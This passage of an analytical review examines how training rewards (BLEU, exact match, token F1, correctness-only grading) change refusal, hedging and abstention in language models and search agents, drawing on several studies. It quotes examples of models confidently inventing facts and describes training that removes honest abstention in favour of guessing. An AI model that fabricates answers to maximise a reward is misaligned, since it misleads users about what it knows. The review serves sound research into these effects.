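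Chang and colleagues then trained each model for one pass over the 5,000 prompts with each of three methods: SFT on the references, GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and GRPO with BLEU against a single reference. The two GRPO versions had the same group size, length limit and learning rate, so only the reward differed. SFT differed in other ways too, including the number of training steps. One pass took about 156 steps with SFT and 1,250 with GRPO, so they also ran SFT for 1,250 steps.

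Chang and colleagues had reason to expect BLEU to work. They took pairs of chatbot answers where a user had already picked a favorite and checked which one BLEU scored higher. With five model-written references per prompt, BLEU agreed with the user 74.2% of the time. The reward model they later trained with agreed 76.7% of the time, and simply choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time. However, some commercial models refused to write references for certain prompts, and the researchers dropped a prompt if even one reference model had refused it. This removed only 11 of 900 prompts, but they were the ones where a refusal was most likely to be the right answer.

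After training, a language model graded the outputs on four benchmarks of general requests. The averages, out of 100, were:

| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, 1,250 steps | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model everywhere and slightly beat it on Llama. With random rewards, the two Qwen models scored only 35.3 and 25.8, so running GRPO alone does not explain the gains. Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which training method had produced each answer. One rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. BLEU training therefore did not produce the broken text that earlier attempts often had,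 and any drop in refusals happened in models that otherwise worked about as well as the alternatives.

### Fewer refusal phrases

To measure refusals, Chang and colleagues searched the benchmark outputs for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and "As an AI". This counts many abstentions as refusals, since "I'm sorry, but I don't have access to today's prices" contains one of the phrases.

The BLEUBERI paper reports refusals as percentages, which we can convert to approximate counts using the number of prompts in each benchmark. It describes the second ArenaHard set as 500 prompts, but its rate of 2.9% would then mean 14.5 refusals, which isn't a whole number. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) lists 750 prompts for that set: 500 on topics such as software and mathematics, and 250 on creative writing. With 750 prompts, the benchmark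 figures reproduce all nine overall rates.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench (80) | ArenaHard v1 (500) | ArenaHard v2 (750) | WildBench (1,024) | Total (2,354) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 1 | 6 | 22 | 52 | 81 (3.4%) |
| | Reward model | 0 | 4 | 33 | 65 | 102 (4.3%) |
| | BLEU | 2 | 5 | 17 | 31 | 55 (2.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 36 (1.5%) |
| | Reward model | 2 | 3 | 31 | 52 | 88 (3.7%) |
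| | BLEU | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 (0.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 7 | 13 | 8 | 50 | 78 (3.3%) |
| | Reward model | 0 | 2 | 15 | 40 | 57 (2.4%) |
| | BLEU | 1 | 7 | 3 | 47 | 58 (2.5%) |

BLEU training produced fewer refusals than SFT in all three models, by 26, 22 and 20. It produced far fewer than training with the reward model in both Qwen models, but about as many in Llama. SFT is the better comparison because it used the same references and because reward models have their own biases about hedges and refusals.

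These counts are small. If each refusal were an independent chance event, the difference between SFT and BLEU would have a standard error of about 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and for Llama, and about 7 for Qwen2.5-3B. Only Qwen2.5-3B's difference is three times its standard error. Chang and colleagues report only one training run per method, so we don't know how much the counts would vary between runs. No single kind of prompt accounts for the drop in every model. WildBench, a set of complex requests from real users, accounts for 21 of the 26 missing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B but only 3 of the 20 in Llama.

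Length also affects these counts, because a longer answer has more places for a stock phrase to turn up, for instance in a letter of apology or a character's dialogue. Every model wrote longer answers after SFT than after BLEU training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 947 tokens after SFT and 686 after BLEU training. Per million tokens, it produced 36 flagged answers after SFT and 34 after BLEU training, while Llama produced 49 and 43, and Qwen2.5-3B produced 12 and 6. Dividing by length probably overcorrects, since real refusals usually come at the start of an answer, however long it is. With that adjustment, only Qwen2.5-3B shows a clear difference between the two kinds of training.

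### What could have caused the drop

The loss of minority wordings under reward maximization doesn't easily explain the gap between the BLEU-trained and SFT models. Chang and colleagues generated the benchmark outputs by always taking the most likely next token, so the SFT models should have dropped those wordings too.

The brevity penalty may explain more. If the reference is a 200-word answer and the model writes a 20-word refusal, the penalty multiplies the refusal's score by $e^{1-200/20}$, or about 0.0001, so it gets almost no reward even if every word matches. The refusal will usually rank last in its group of eight, and GRPO will make it less likely. SFT doesn't directly penalize the model's own refusals in this way.

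When the reference does refuse, BLEU should work the other way. Refusals are short and formulaic, so one refusal tends to match another well, whereas two good long answers to the same prompt may share few phrases. Chang and colleagues show a good answer scoring 0.18, for example. Suppose a refusal scores 0.4 against a refusing reference, a full answer scores 0.15 against a full reference, and mismatched pairs score 0. If a share $q$ of the references for some type of request refuse, refusing has the higher expected score when

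$$0.4q > 0.15(1-q), \qquad \text{or } q > 0.27.$$

BLEU could thus teach a model to refuse a type of request that most of its references answer. The low refusal counts after BLEU training suggest that few of the 5,000 references refused, though Chang and colleagues don't report how many did. If so, the same training on a dataset full of refusals might have raised the rate.

BLEUBERI also doesn't report refusals for the base models or the longer SFT run, so we can't tell whether BLEU training removed refusals or SFT added them, or whether SFT would have reached the same refusal rate as BLEU training after as many steps.

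Even if the drop in refusals is real, it may not be a bad thing. The benchmark prompts are ordinary requests for help and were not chosen to test whether a model declines when it should. Some of the missing refusals may have been needless apologies, and others may have been honest statements that the model lacked a file or a current fact. Someone could sort the 81 flagged SFT answers and 55 flagged BLEU answers from Qwen2.5-7B by hand in an afternoon, and would learn more about honesty from that than from the totals.

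### Claims that hold up better

Chang and colleagues found fewer false claims with BLEU training, whereas we might expect more if BLEU had taught the models to guess where they would otherwise have held back. They tested the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with VeriScore, a tool that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. The table gives precision, the share of claims that the search results supported, with the average number of claims per answer in brackets.

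| Questions | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 57.2% (4.2) | 56.0% (9.2) | 63.9% (6.7) |
| LongFact | 82.6% (42) | 81.6% (44) | 84.9% (50) |
| AskHistorians | 48.4% (29) | 45.0% (30) | 49.4% (30) |

The BLEU model had the highest precision on all three sets. On FreshQA, some of its lead over the reward model could come from making fewer claims. The two models scored about the same on VeriScore's combined measure, which also rewards making enough supported claims (60.5 for BLEU and 60.7 for the reward model). On LongFact, though, the BLEU model made the most claims and still had the largest share supported.

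This is good evidence that BLEU did not make the model less accurate, but weak evidence about hedging, because a model can be right more often and still sound equally sure of everything. VeriScore's combined measure also gives 0 to any answer without a supported claim, so "I don't know" scores no higher than a false answer.

One published example, a FreshQA question about the age of the world's oldest verified living person, shows that an answer can be precise without being honest. All three versions named Kane Tanaka, who had died in April 2022, and each gave a different, wrong birth date. The BLEU model hedged on points nobody doubts, noting that the title can change hands "as individuals pass away" and that "it's possible" someone will set a new record. But it gave an invented birth date and stated that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023, with no hedge on either except a mention of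 its "last update".

The hedging helped the BLEU answer's score. VeriScore treated the remark about the title changing hands and the statement that Tanaka had lived through the First World War as claims, and marked both as supported. It marked most of the BLEU answer's 19 claims as supported, against three of seven for the SFT answer. Some of the gain in precision could therefore come from padding answers with safe statements, though one example isn't enough to show how much. The checking was also unreliable. The reward-model answer's false claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person in October 2023 appears three times among the extracted claims, in slightly different words, and VeriScore marked it as supported twice and as unsupported once.

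A contrary example is the question of how many Chinese paddlefish are left in the wild. The SFT and reward-model answers both included the phrase "it is believed", while the BLEU answer stated without a hedge that the species is extinct and none are left. BLEU training may have removed a hedge here, but the reader didn't need it, and Chang and colleagues rate the BLEU answer as more precise than the reward model's.

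### "Certainly!"

The hedge calculations assume that training suppresses words the references lack, but BLEU training made at least one such phrase more common. After training, Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% that way, although the base models rarely used the phrase and fewer than 1% of the references contain it. "Certainly!" lowers the score of most answers, just as "I think" would.

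Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit Qwen already had from pretraining. Llama didn't pick up the "Certainly!" opener, and the Qwen models trained on the reward model picked up a different one, "Sure!", which began 35.2% and 70.6% of their answers. A plausible mechanism is that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. The Qwen base models sometimes strayed from the request, in one case into an unrelated coding exercise. If outputs that opened with "Certainly!" did the task more often, they would have scored well despite the wasted word, and training would have reinforced the opener along with the rest of the output.

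"Sure!" expresses willingness, not confidence in a fact, so its spread isn't a sign of overconfidence. It also doesn't explain the refusal counts, since the models that said "Sure!" most often also refused most often. But its spread does show that a small, consistent penalty doesn't determine whether a phrase survives training. A hedge could spread in the same way if it tended to come with better answers, or disappear faster than its own penalty would suggest if it tended to come with worse ones.

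### PrefBERT and a later comparison

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 ratings to compare ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two learned scorers, but they didn't measure hedging, refusal or calibration. Their own scorer, PrefBERT, is a small model with 150 million parameters, trained on about 19,000 rated answers. It reads the reference and the output together and predicts the output's quality rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of shared words doesn't directly determine this reward, so a hedge lowers it only if the raters marked down similar answers.

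The SFT version of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes answered "I don't know". Asked why scientists see the Big Bang as a singular event, it began "We don't know. It's just the best model we have right now." Li and colleagues partly attribute such answers to the references, about a third of which came from a Reddit forum where people explain things casually. They describe the ROUGE-L model, trained on the same references, as generic and repetitive, but don't say it tended to admit ignorance. This is weak evidence that SFT copies the references' admissions of ignorance and overlap rewards don't. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so that model may have stayed close to the assistant it started as.

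Four of the co-authors rated the answers of seven models, and they gave the SFT model no credit for its doubt. Its average score was the lowest, at 1.93 out of 5, against 3.31 for the ROUGE-L model and 3.36 for the PrefBERT model. That seems fair for the Big Bang answer, since physicists can say a good deal more than "we don't know". But the raters also missed confident invention. Asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model described an actor in Kannada films, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model described an actor in Malayalam films, and the PrefBERT model described the founder of a furniture company, all without hedging. Li and colleagues praised the PrefBERT model's answer for its depth and context.

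All five quoted PrefBERT outputs open with "Certainly!". Because PrefBERT doesn't count shared words and the models were again Qwen, this supports the view that the opener comes from Qwen and GRPO rather than BLEU.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later used BLEU as a baseline in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* and got worse results with it. They trained the same two Qwen base models on 10,000 prompts, with references written by GPT-4o-mini. On five instruction-following benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 23.8 with BLEU, 26.7 with SFT and 28.8 with a reward model. The larger model averaged 31.6, 36.3 and 37.3, respectively. So BLEU's near-parity with reward models depends on the set-up. The comparison also covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but none of its benchmarks measures hedging or refusal.

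Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative reward that is also lexical but would treat hedges differently. A language model picks out keywords for the main facts and concepts in the reference, about 15% of its words. Half of the reward depends on whether the output contains these keywords in the same order, and the other half on features such as length and formatting. Other words don't affect the first half, so adding "I think" to a correct answer doesn't lower that half. But hedges in the reference are unlikely to be picked as keywords, so training on this reward would do little to teach a model to hedge where the references do.

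## Search agents trained on exact match and token F1

The refusal counts from the BLEUBERI experiment included both needless apologies and honest admissions of ignorance. Researchers who work on search agents can separate the two more easily by deleting the evidence for an answer from the documents an agent searches, then checking whether the agent still answers.

### How a search agent earns its reward

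*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a recipe that many of these agents follow. The model reasons about a question and writes a search query. A program runs the query on a copy of Wikipedia and adds the best-matching passages to the model's text. The model continues, searching again if needed, and then writes a short answer in a marked block. The reward is exact match on that answer.

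The recipe provides no way to abstain. The prompt tells the model to search any number of times and to answer once it needs no more information, but not what to do if the searches fail. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer block, the program adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and has the model continue. The program therefore treats "I can't find this" as an error when it appears outside an answer block. Inside the block, the same words score 0 because the references are all ordinary answers.

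Two other agents from 2025 earn token F1 instead. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains its agent in two stages. In the first, which uses only 350 questions, the agent earns 0.5 for searching and 0.5 for following the format, whether or not its answer is right. In the second, it earns the F1 score of its answer, minus 2 if it breaks the format. *ReSearch* (2025) combines F1 with a format check. In the version Jayadas and colleagues tested, a correctly formatted answer that shares no words with the reference still earns 0.1.

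### Deleting the evidence

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested whether training on exact match makes agents stop abstaining. They used 1,114 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each question has a known passage that states the answer. To delete the evidence, they searched for the question, the article title together with the answer, and the passage itself, then hid related passages that gave the answer away. They repeated this until the searches found no more such passages, for up to four rounds, and dropped any question if they couldn't confirm that the evidence was gone. They told the agent in the prompt that it could answer ABSTAIN, and also counted phrases such as "I do not know" and "insufficient information" as abstaining.

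Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of training on exact match, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the random seed. In single runs on other models, the rate fell from 36.3% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 5.0% to 2.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely abstained even before training.

One question was about the childhood nickname that the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred. With the evidence hidden, the agent trained on exact match invented a plausible nickname. The released Search-R1 model tried variants of the same search three times and then hedged in prose without formally abstaining, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer. The abstention rate therefore misses some expressions of doubt. It also counts an agent as failing to abstain if it answers correctly from memory.

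### Why abstaining disappears

Exact match gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, so a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. That explains why the agents stopped abstaining on the training questions, all of which had answers. But they also stopped abstaining on questions without evidence, which did not appear in training. One likely reason is that ABSTAIN is the same word on every question. When training makes a wrong name less likely, the effect should mostly be limited to questions where that name might come up. Penalties for ABSTAIN all make the same output less likely, whichever question they come from, and no training question rewarded it.

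How often an agent abstains also depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues also tested seven released search agents with the agents' own prompts, and none abstained on more than 0.3% of the deleted-evidence questions in either test set. Most of those prompts don't mention abstaining, so these rates are weak evidence of what training did. With the prompt that permits abstaining, the released Search-R1 abstained on 36.6% of the questions, compared with 49.2% for its base model. On seven ordinary question sets, its abstention rate was 5 to 15 percentage points lower than the base model's.

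Search-R1 kept most of its tendency to abstain, whereas a Qwen2.5-7B model that Yang and colleagues trained with the permissive prompt ended with an abstention rate of 1.4%. Search-R1 may have rarely abstained during training because its prompt didn't suggest it, and reinforcement learning can only discourage behavior that occurs during training. The two models also trained on different questions, so the prompt may not fully explain the gap.

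### Were the lost abstentions any good?

An agent that abstains for good reason should abstain much more often when the evidence is missing. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted. Search-R1, for example, abstained on 36.6% of questions without evidence and 30.2% of questions with it. Much of the abstaining that training removed was therefore only weakly related to whether the corpus contained the evidence.

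However, this comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they can fail to find evidence that is in the corpus. Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer than a fifth of the questions correctly even when the evidence was there. If it abstained after a failed search, it was right to do so, even if the corpus contained the passage.

Results on the seven ordinary question sets give another way to judge the abstentions. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and precision (the share of attempted answers that were right), and the shares of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from those figures.

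| Agent | Prompt permits abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | yes | 28.8% | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after exact match | yes | 36.5% | 61.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | yes | 26.8% | 67.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after exact match | yes | 41.7% | 56.0% | 2.3% |
| Search-R1 | no | 38.4% | 61.6% | 0.0% |
| Search-R1 | yes | 34.3% | 43.7% | 22.0% |

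Training Qwen on exact match added about 8 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is an improvement only for someone who would accept 2.6 extra errors for each extra right answer. With the same reward, Llama gave 15 more right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones, because it had been guessing all along and became better at finding answers.

The two Search-R1 rows differ only in the prompt. When the prompt allowed it to abstain, the agent gave about 4 fewer right answers and 18 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining at random equally often would have removed 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones. So even after training on exact match, the agent had a limited ability to tell which of its answers were doubtful, but its usual prompt gave it no way to use it.

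### How partial credit changes the incentive

Token F1 should make guessing even more attractive. One question in Yang and colleagues' test asks who wrote a song, and the reference answer is "Phil Hanseroth". The wrong answer "Tim Hanseroth", a bandmate's name, gets an F1 of 0.5, while an abstention gets 0.

If a wrong guess earns $s$ on average, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

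$$p + (1-p)s.$$

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for the same agents, so we can use it to estimate $s$. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on exact match averaged 0.422 on exact match and 0.496 on F1, so its non-matching answers scored about 0.13 on F1 on average. Some of those were right answers in different words, so 0.1 is a reasonable guess for $s$, the score of wrong answers. An answer with a 5% chance of being right would then average 0.05 under exact match and 0.145 under F1, and one with no chance of being right would average 0 and 0.1.

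GRPO makes this difference larger. If no output in a group names the right songwriter, the model learns nothing from that group under exact match. Under F1, if one output says "Tim Hanseroth" and the other four score 0, that output gets an advantage of +2 and any abstention among the other four gets −0.5. Partial credit can therefore discourage abstaining even on questions the agent never answers correctly.

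F1 is more lenient towards hedges inside the answer, though. In the Canberra example, "probably Canberra" scores two-thirds under F1 and zero under exact match. Early in training, Xu and colleagues' F1 agent wrote slightly longer answers than their exact-match agent, with an average length of 2.85 against 2.42. They don't say whether any of the extra words were hedges.

### What the comparisons measured

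Three studies compared the two rewards by training otherwise similar agents. Song and colleagues found a large advantage for F1 when they scored agents by how often the answer contained the reference. Averaged over three question sets, the F1 agent scored 60.6% and the exact-match agent 39.7%, though the gap on one set, HotpotQA, was only 3.4 points.

The rewards had different scales, however. Exact match gave 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while F1 ranged from 0 to 1, and both deducted 2 points for breaking the format. That penalty equalled the difference between a right and a wrong answer under exact match, but was twice the difference under F1. We therefore can't attribute the improvement to partial credit alone. Jayadas and colleagues also point out that the comparison used a single seed.

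Song and colleagues tried a third reward, which gave a score of 1 whenever the reference appeared anywhere in the answer. Because it didn't penalize extra words, a hedged answer like "I think it is Canberra" would score as high as "Canberra", but so would a padded answer or a list of candidates like "Canberra or Sydney". The resulting agent did almost as well as the F1 agent, at 59.5%, but often wrote long answers with irrelevant material around the right one.

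Jayadas and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, with three seeds per reward. After the same amount of training, their 0.8-billion-parameter agents averaged 27.1% accuracy with exact match, 30.5% with F1, and 30.7% with F1 plus the 0.1 floor. Exact match came last with every seed. On questions that need several searches, 22.8% of the exact-match agents' attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. In most of these attempts the agent kept going until it hit a limit, so they aren't abstentions. The floor doesn't specifically discourage abstaining, since a well-formed "I don't know" would get the same 0.1 as a well-formed wrong name.

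Xu and colleagues got the opposite ranking. Their larger F1 agent averaged 39.1% accuracy and their exact-match agent 42.2%. As F1 training went on, the agent left more and more questions unanswered, but its accuracy on the questions it still answered stayed about the same. That accuracy should have risen if the agent had been withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, so the F1 reward doesn't seem to have taught it to hold back when unsure.

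Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both scoring 0, so the agent can learn the simpler behavior of not answering. This can't fully explain it, because exact match also scores missing and wrong answers the same way, yet their exact-match agent was more stable. F1's partial credit should also favor guessing over not answering. Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse in their own F1 agents and say its trigger remains unknown. These results suggest that predicting an agent's behavior from its incentives alone is unreliable.

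To fix this, Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for ending without an answer and another 0.1 for never searching. With these penalties, the F1 agent reached 42.9% and overtook the one trained on exact match. Giving no answer now scores worse than giving a wrong one. An explicit "I don't know" in the answer block would presumably avoid the no-answer penalty but earn nothing, though they didn't test for such responses.

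None of the three studies measured whether agents abstained when they should. Yang and colleagues included the released R1-Searcher and ReSearch agents in their audit, and both abstained on 0.0% of deleted-evidence questions overall, compared with 0.2% for Search-R1. But the agents each used their own prompts, and the rates are too close to zero to show which reward discourages abstaining more. The argument that F1 is worse for abstention is therefore based on arithmetic.

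### Replacing the string match with a judge

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents with a reward that used no word matching. A language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and other reward terms scored the agent's citations. The prompt explicitly allowed "not enough information", which they counted as a refusal. They also trained baseline agents that earned nothing for abstaining, to compare with a method that rewards it. These baseline agents abstained on only 0.2% to 1.7% of test questions and answered 44% to 52% wrongly.

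So an agent may almost never abstain even when its reward accepts any correct wording. This suggests that the lack of credit for abstaining matters more than the string comparison. The baselines don't show how much training reduced abstention, though, because Zhang and colleagues don't give the original model's abstention rate. Some of the agents were first trained with SFT on 5,000 successful searches, and these already abstained on 0.0% of questions before reinforcement learning began.

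The choice of training questions probably added to the pressure against abstaining. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in some trial runs and wrong in others, and on these a right-or-wrong reward penalizes abstaining.

They then added unanswerable questions to the training data and kept the right-or-wrong reward. For agents without the SFT stage, the results were:

| Unanswerable share of training questions | Abstained | Right | Precision |
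|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 58.8% |

With 10% unanswerable questions in training, the agent became slightly more accurate and more precise. Going from 20% to 30% lowered accuracy by 12 points and raised precision by only one, so most of the additional abstentions were no better chosen than random ones. For agents that had gone through SFT, even 30% unanswerable questions raised abstention to only 1.8%, probably because they had abstained too rarely for the reward to reinforce abstention. Changing the training questions can therefore restore abstention without changing how the reward compares answers, but the effect depends heavily on the model's initial behavior.

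Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward for abstaining on any question. Agents without the SFT stage abstained on 99.9% of questions when the reward was only 0.05, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When no answer in a group is correct, a reward of 0.05 gives abstention the same advantage over wrong answers as a reward of 1 would, and an untrained search agent is often wrong. Agents that had gone through SFT started with 53% accuracy and didn't collapse into abstaining on almost everything. With a reward of 0.2, they abstained on 23.9% of questions. Their precision rose from 55.9% to 64.9%, but the share of all questions they answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

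## Reasoning models trained only on right answers

The search agents trained with a language model as judge almost never abstained, although the judge accepted any correct wording. Mathematics allows a cleaner test of whether word overlap discourages abstention, because the answers have almost no wording to match. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with a correctness reward that depends only on the final answer, often a number in a marked box. Hedging outside the box doesn't affect this reward, but a model that abstains can't earn it, so word overlap would not explain a drop in abstention after this training.

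### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. They assume a grader that gives every response 1 or 0, always gives abstentions 0, and accepts at least one answer to each question. However unsure the model is, at least one candidate answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, or 0.003, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

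The proof doesn't cover questions with no acceptable answer, where a guess and an abstention both score 0. It also shows only which response scores highest, not what training will produce. If a model stops abstaining on unanswerable questions too, the habit of guessing has probably spread from answerable ones, as it seems to have done in the search agents. The proof doesn't cover hedged answers either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedges, omitted details and requests for clarification.

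They trace the guesses to pretraining rather than to the reward. A model that fits its pretraining text well will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace those errors with abstentions, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward abstaining.

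They mainly criticize benchmarks, which influence which models developers release. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth was WildBench, which Chang and colleagues also used to grade their BLEU-trained models. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors, so an abstention may score below a partly false answer.

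*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version in *Nature*, adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that change, but an accuracy leaderboard would show only the seven-point drop in right answers.

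Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question how many points a wrong answer loses. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. With the penalty stated, the answer-twice method improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero, where they changed the method to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

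### What happens when models train this way

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer, from memory, factual questions from NaturalQuestions. They used GRPO with a correctness reward and, separately, SFT on the reference answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
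| | Correctness reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | SFT | 30.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| | Correctness reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

Both methods eliminated abstention. SFT did so without any reward, presumably because every reference gave an answer. The correctness reward improved accuracy much more than SFT did, and Llama trained with it gave fewer wrong answers than before training.

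After Qwen stopped abstaining, it gave 14 more right answers and 18.5 more wrong ones per 100 questions on NaturalQuestions. On TriviaQA, a set of easier general-knowledge questions that Qwen did not train on, it gave 14.5 more right answers and only 2.5 more wrong ones per 100. It had previously abstained on 17% of the TriviaQA questions, so many of those abstentions were probably unnecessary.

Gao and colleagues also looked at the groups of answers that the untrained models produced. Most groups that mixed abstentions with attempted answers contained no right answer, so they provided no training signal. Abstention still fell to zero early in training, so the minority of groups with a right answer must have been enough to remove it everywhere.

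### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested whether the same thing happens with mathematics problems that have no answer. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each output with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know." in the answer box if it didn't know. They call this response a refusal, but it is an abstention.

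OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering solvable ones. It deleted a condition, made one vague or contradictory, or removed the question. One original problem lists consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and asks which number was erased if the rest average 35 7/17. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so it has many solutions. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there had been 18 numbers, though nothing in the problem implies this, and its algebra from there correctly gave 37.

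Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training on solvable problems alone, and on 8% afterward. Abstention fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. But the models had not abstained much even before training, averaging between 0 and 20% across three test sets, so the training can't have caused most of their invented answers to unanswerable questions.

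Song, Shi and Zhao then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know." as the answer to these. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions when trained without and with this change. SelfAware contains factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and SUM contains the altered competition problems.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
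|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

The larger models now abstained far more often than before any training, so the added problems did more than reverse the earlier decline in abstention. The smallest model's abstention rate barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but reached about 90% when 30% were. Like the search agents that had gone through SFT, it may have abstained too rarely at first to learn from the reward.

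The models did learn to tell solvable math problems from unsolvable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still got 85% of ordinary school problems right, down from 90%. On a set of 40 competition problems, the three Qwen models' accuracy fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

The SelfAware result is harder to interpret. Song, Shi and Zhao take it as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but all their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than mathematics would also have reached 99%. The training data could also encourage needless abstention. In a manual check, about 13% of the problems o3-mini had altered to be unanswerable did not qualify, and if any of those still had a solution, the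 reward favored abstaining on it. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) used the same collection for training, deducted a point for "I don't know" on answerable problems, and measured how often that response occurred.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more than mathematics. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. For three science and mathematics datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

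Their definition of abstention includes caveats, expressions of uncertainty and partial answers that point out what is missing, as well as a boxed "I don't know". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 had 24% lower recall on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. Recall also fell on mathematics and science, and the models often made up the missing information. However, both had learned to reason through SFT on solutions written by other reasoning models. That training did not reward them for correctness, so the drop could have come from imitating solutions that always end in an answer.

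Comparing Tülu 3's training stages is more informative, because its developers released a copy of the model after each one. The first stage was SFT, and the second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The third rewarded the model for right answers to mathematics problems and for following instructions that a program could check. Recall mostly rose during the first two stages and fell in the third, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that clear-cut rewards for correctness affect how the model handles questions without a clear answer.

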